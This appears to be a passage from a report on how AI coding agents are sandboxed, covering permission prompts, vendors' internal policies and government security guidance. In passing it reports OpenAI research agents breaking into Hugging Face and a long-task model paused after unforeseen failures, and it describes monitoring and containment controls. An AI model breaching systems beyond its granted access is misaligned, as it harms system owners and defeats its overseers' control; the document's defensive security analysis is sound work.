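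An agent that needs more access can request it. According to Anthropic, the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox can prompt the user to confirm a new domain. Devin can request access to a destination for the rest of a session. For the test-fixing agent, this might mean access to one private package registry until the tests pass.

Such requests are approval prompts too, so they help only if they are rare. People may take decisions more seriously when they face fewer of them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence at best, because a user may reject a plan just to get a different design.

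Requests also work less well when nobody is available to approve them. An agent that asks for access to a new site at midnight may have to wait until morning, unless an automated reviewer decides instead. A vendor can reduce these delays by including common package registries in the default list and requiring requests only for unusual sites.

### How do vendors run their own agents?

OpenAI (2026) described in May how its employees use Codex. Its policy is stricter than the product's default in some ways and looser in others.

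| Setting | Local Codex by default | OpenAI's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On, but the user can turn it off | Required |
| Where the agent can write | The project and temporary folders | Also known development folders |
| Network access for commands | None | Some sites allowed, some blocked, and approval needed for unfamiliar ones |
| Web search | Stored results | Stored results only |
| Requests to go beyond the sandbox | The user decides | An automated reviewer can approve them |

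OpenAI also lets some common commands, such as those that list or display pull requests, run outside the sandbox without approval. It keeps Codex's login credentials in the computer's secure storage and records what the agent does. When security software flags unusual behaviour, an AI system uses those records to help work out what the user and the agent were trying to do, and the security team reviews its analysis.

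The main difference is that OpenAI's employees cannot turn the protection off. They get access beyond the default through specific exceptions rather than Full Access mode. Customers can copy this policy with the same settings, but someone has to write and update the rules.

The policy covers employees' use of Codex on their own computers, so it does not show how OpenAI contained the research agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI then developed new tests, began monitoring the whole course of a task, and gave users more control.

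Anthropic's internal default for Claude Code is auto mode, the same default most customers get. But its developers also routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company says it would have rejected a year earlier. It argues that the benefits of capable agents now justify more access if other limits contain the damage. A customer without a security team to set those limits has less reason to do the same.

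### What do governments recommend?

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance that favours narrow access for AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) calls strict adherence to least privilege critical and advises never granting agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It warns that organizations often grant permissions too broadly when they design a system. In a hypothetical example, an attacker who compromises one of a procurement agent's tools can approve payments because the agent has more access than it needs. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the agencies put resilience ahead of efficiency.

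The agencies also say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies that let coding agents work on private code would find this hard to follow. The advice to limit access is easier to apply because it lets them keep using the agents.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, gave more specific advice in August after several incidents with AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends network controls that deny connections by default where possible, with allowlists or proxies for the connections an agent needs. It also recommends short-lived credentials limited to the task, and advises against relying solely on safeguards built into the model or agent software. The advice is interim while the NCSC prepares formal guidance.

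Codex cloud's offline agent phase follows the NCSC's network advice closely. Jules, Devin and Cursor's cloud agents do not follow it by default, because they start with open internet access. The advice applies "where possible", which allows exceptions for agents that need many sites. But Cursor and Devin already let customers set an allowlist, so a narrower default is technically possible for them.

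The NCSC had earlier recommended that agents have only the access they need, for the shortest time required, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Greenberg reports that the NCSC also recommends secure defaults.

The US standards agency, NIST, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury says the initiative covers ways to define and limit agents' permissions. NIST has also proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to single-agent and multi-agent systems. Davidovich and colleagues based their strictest level on the same catalogue, which includes least privilege, but they do not claim that this level meets NIST's requirements.
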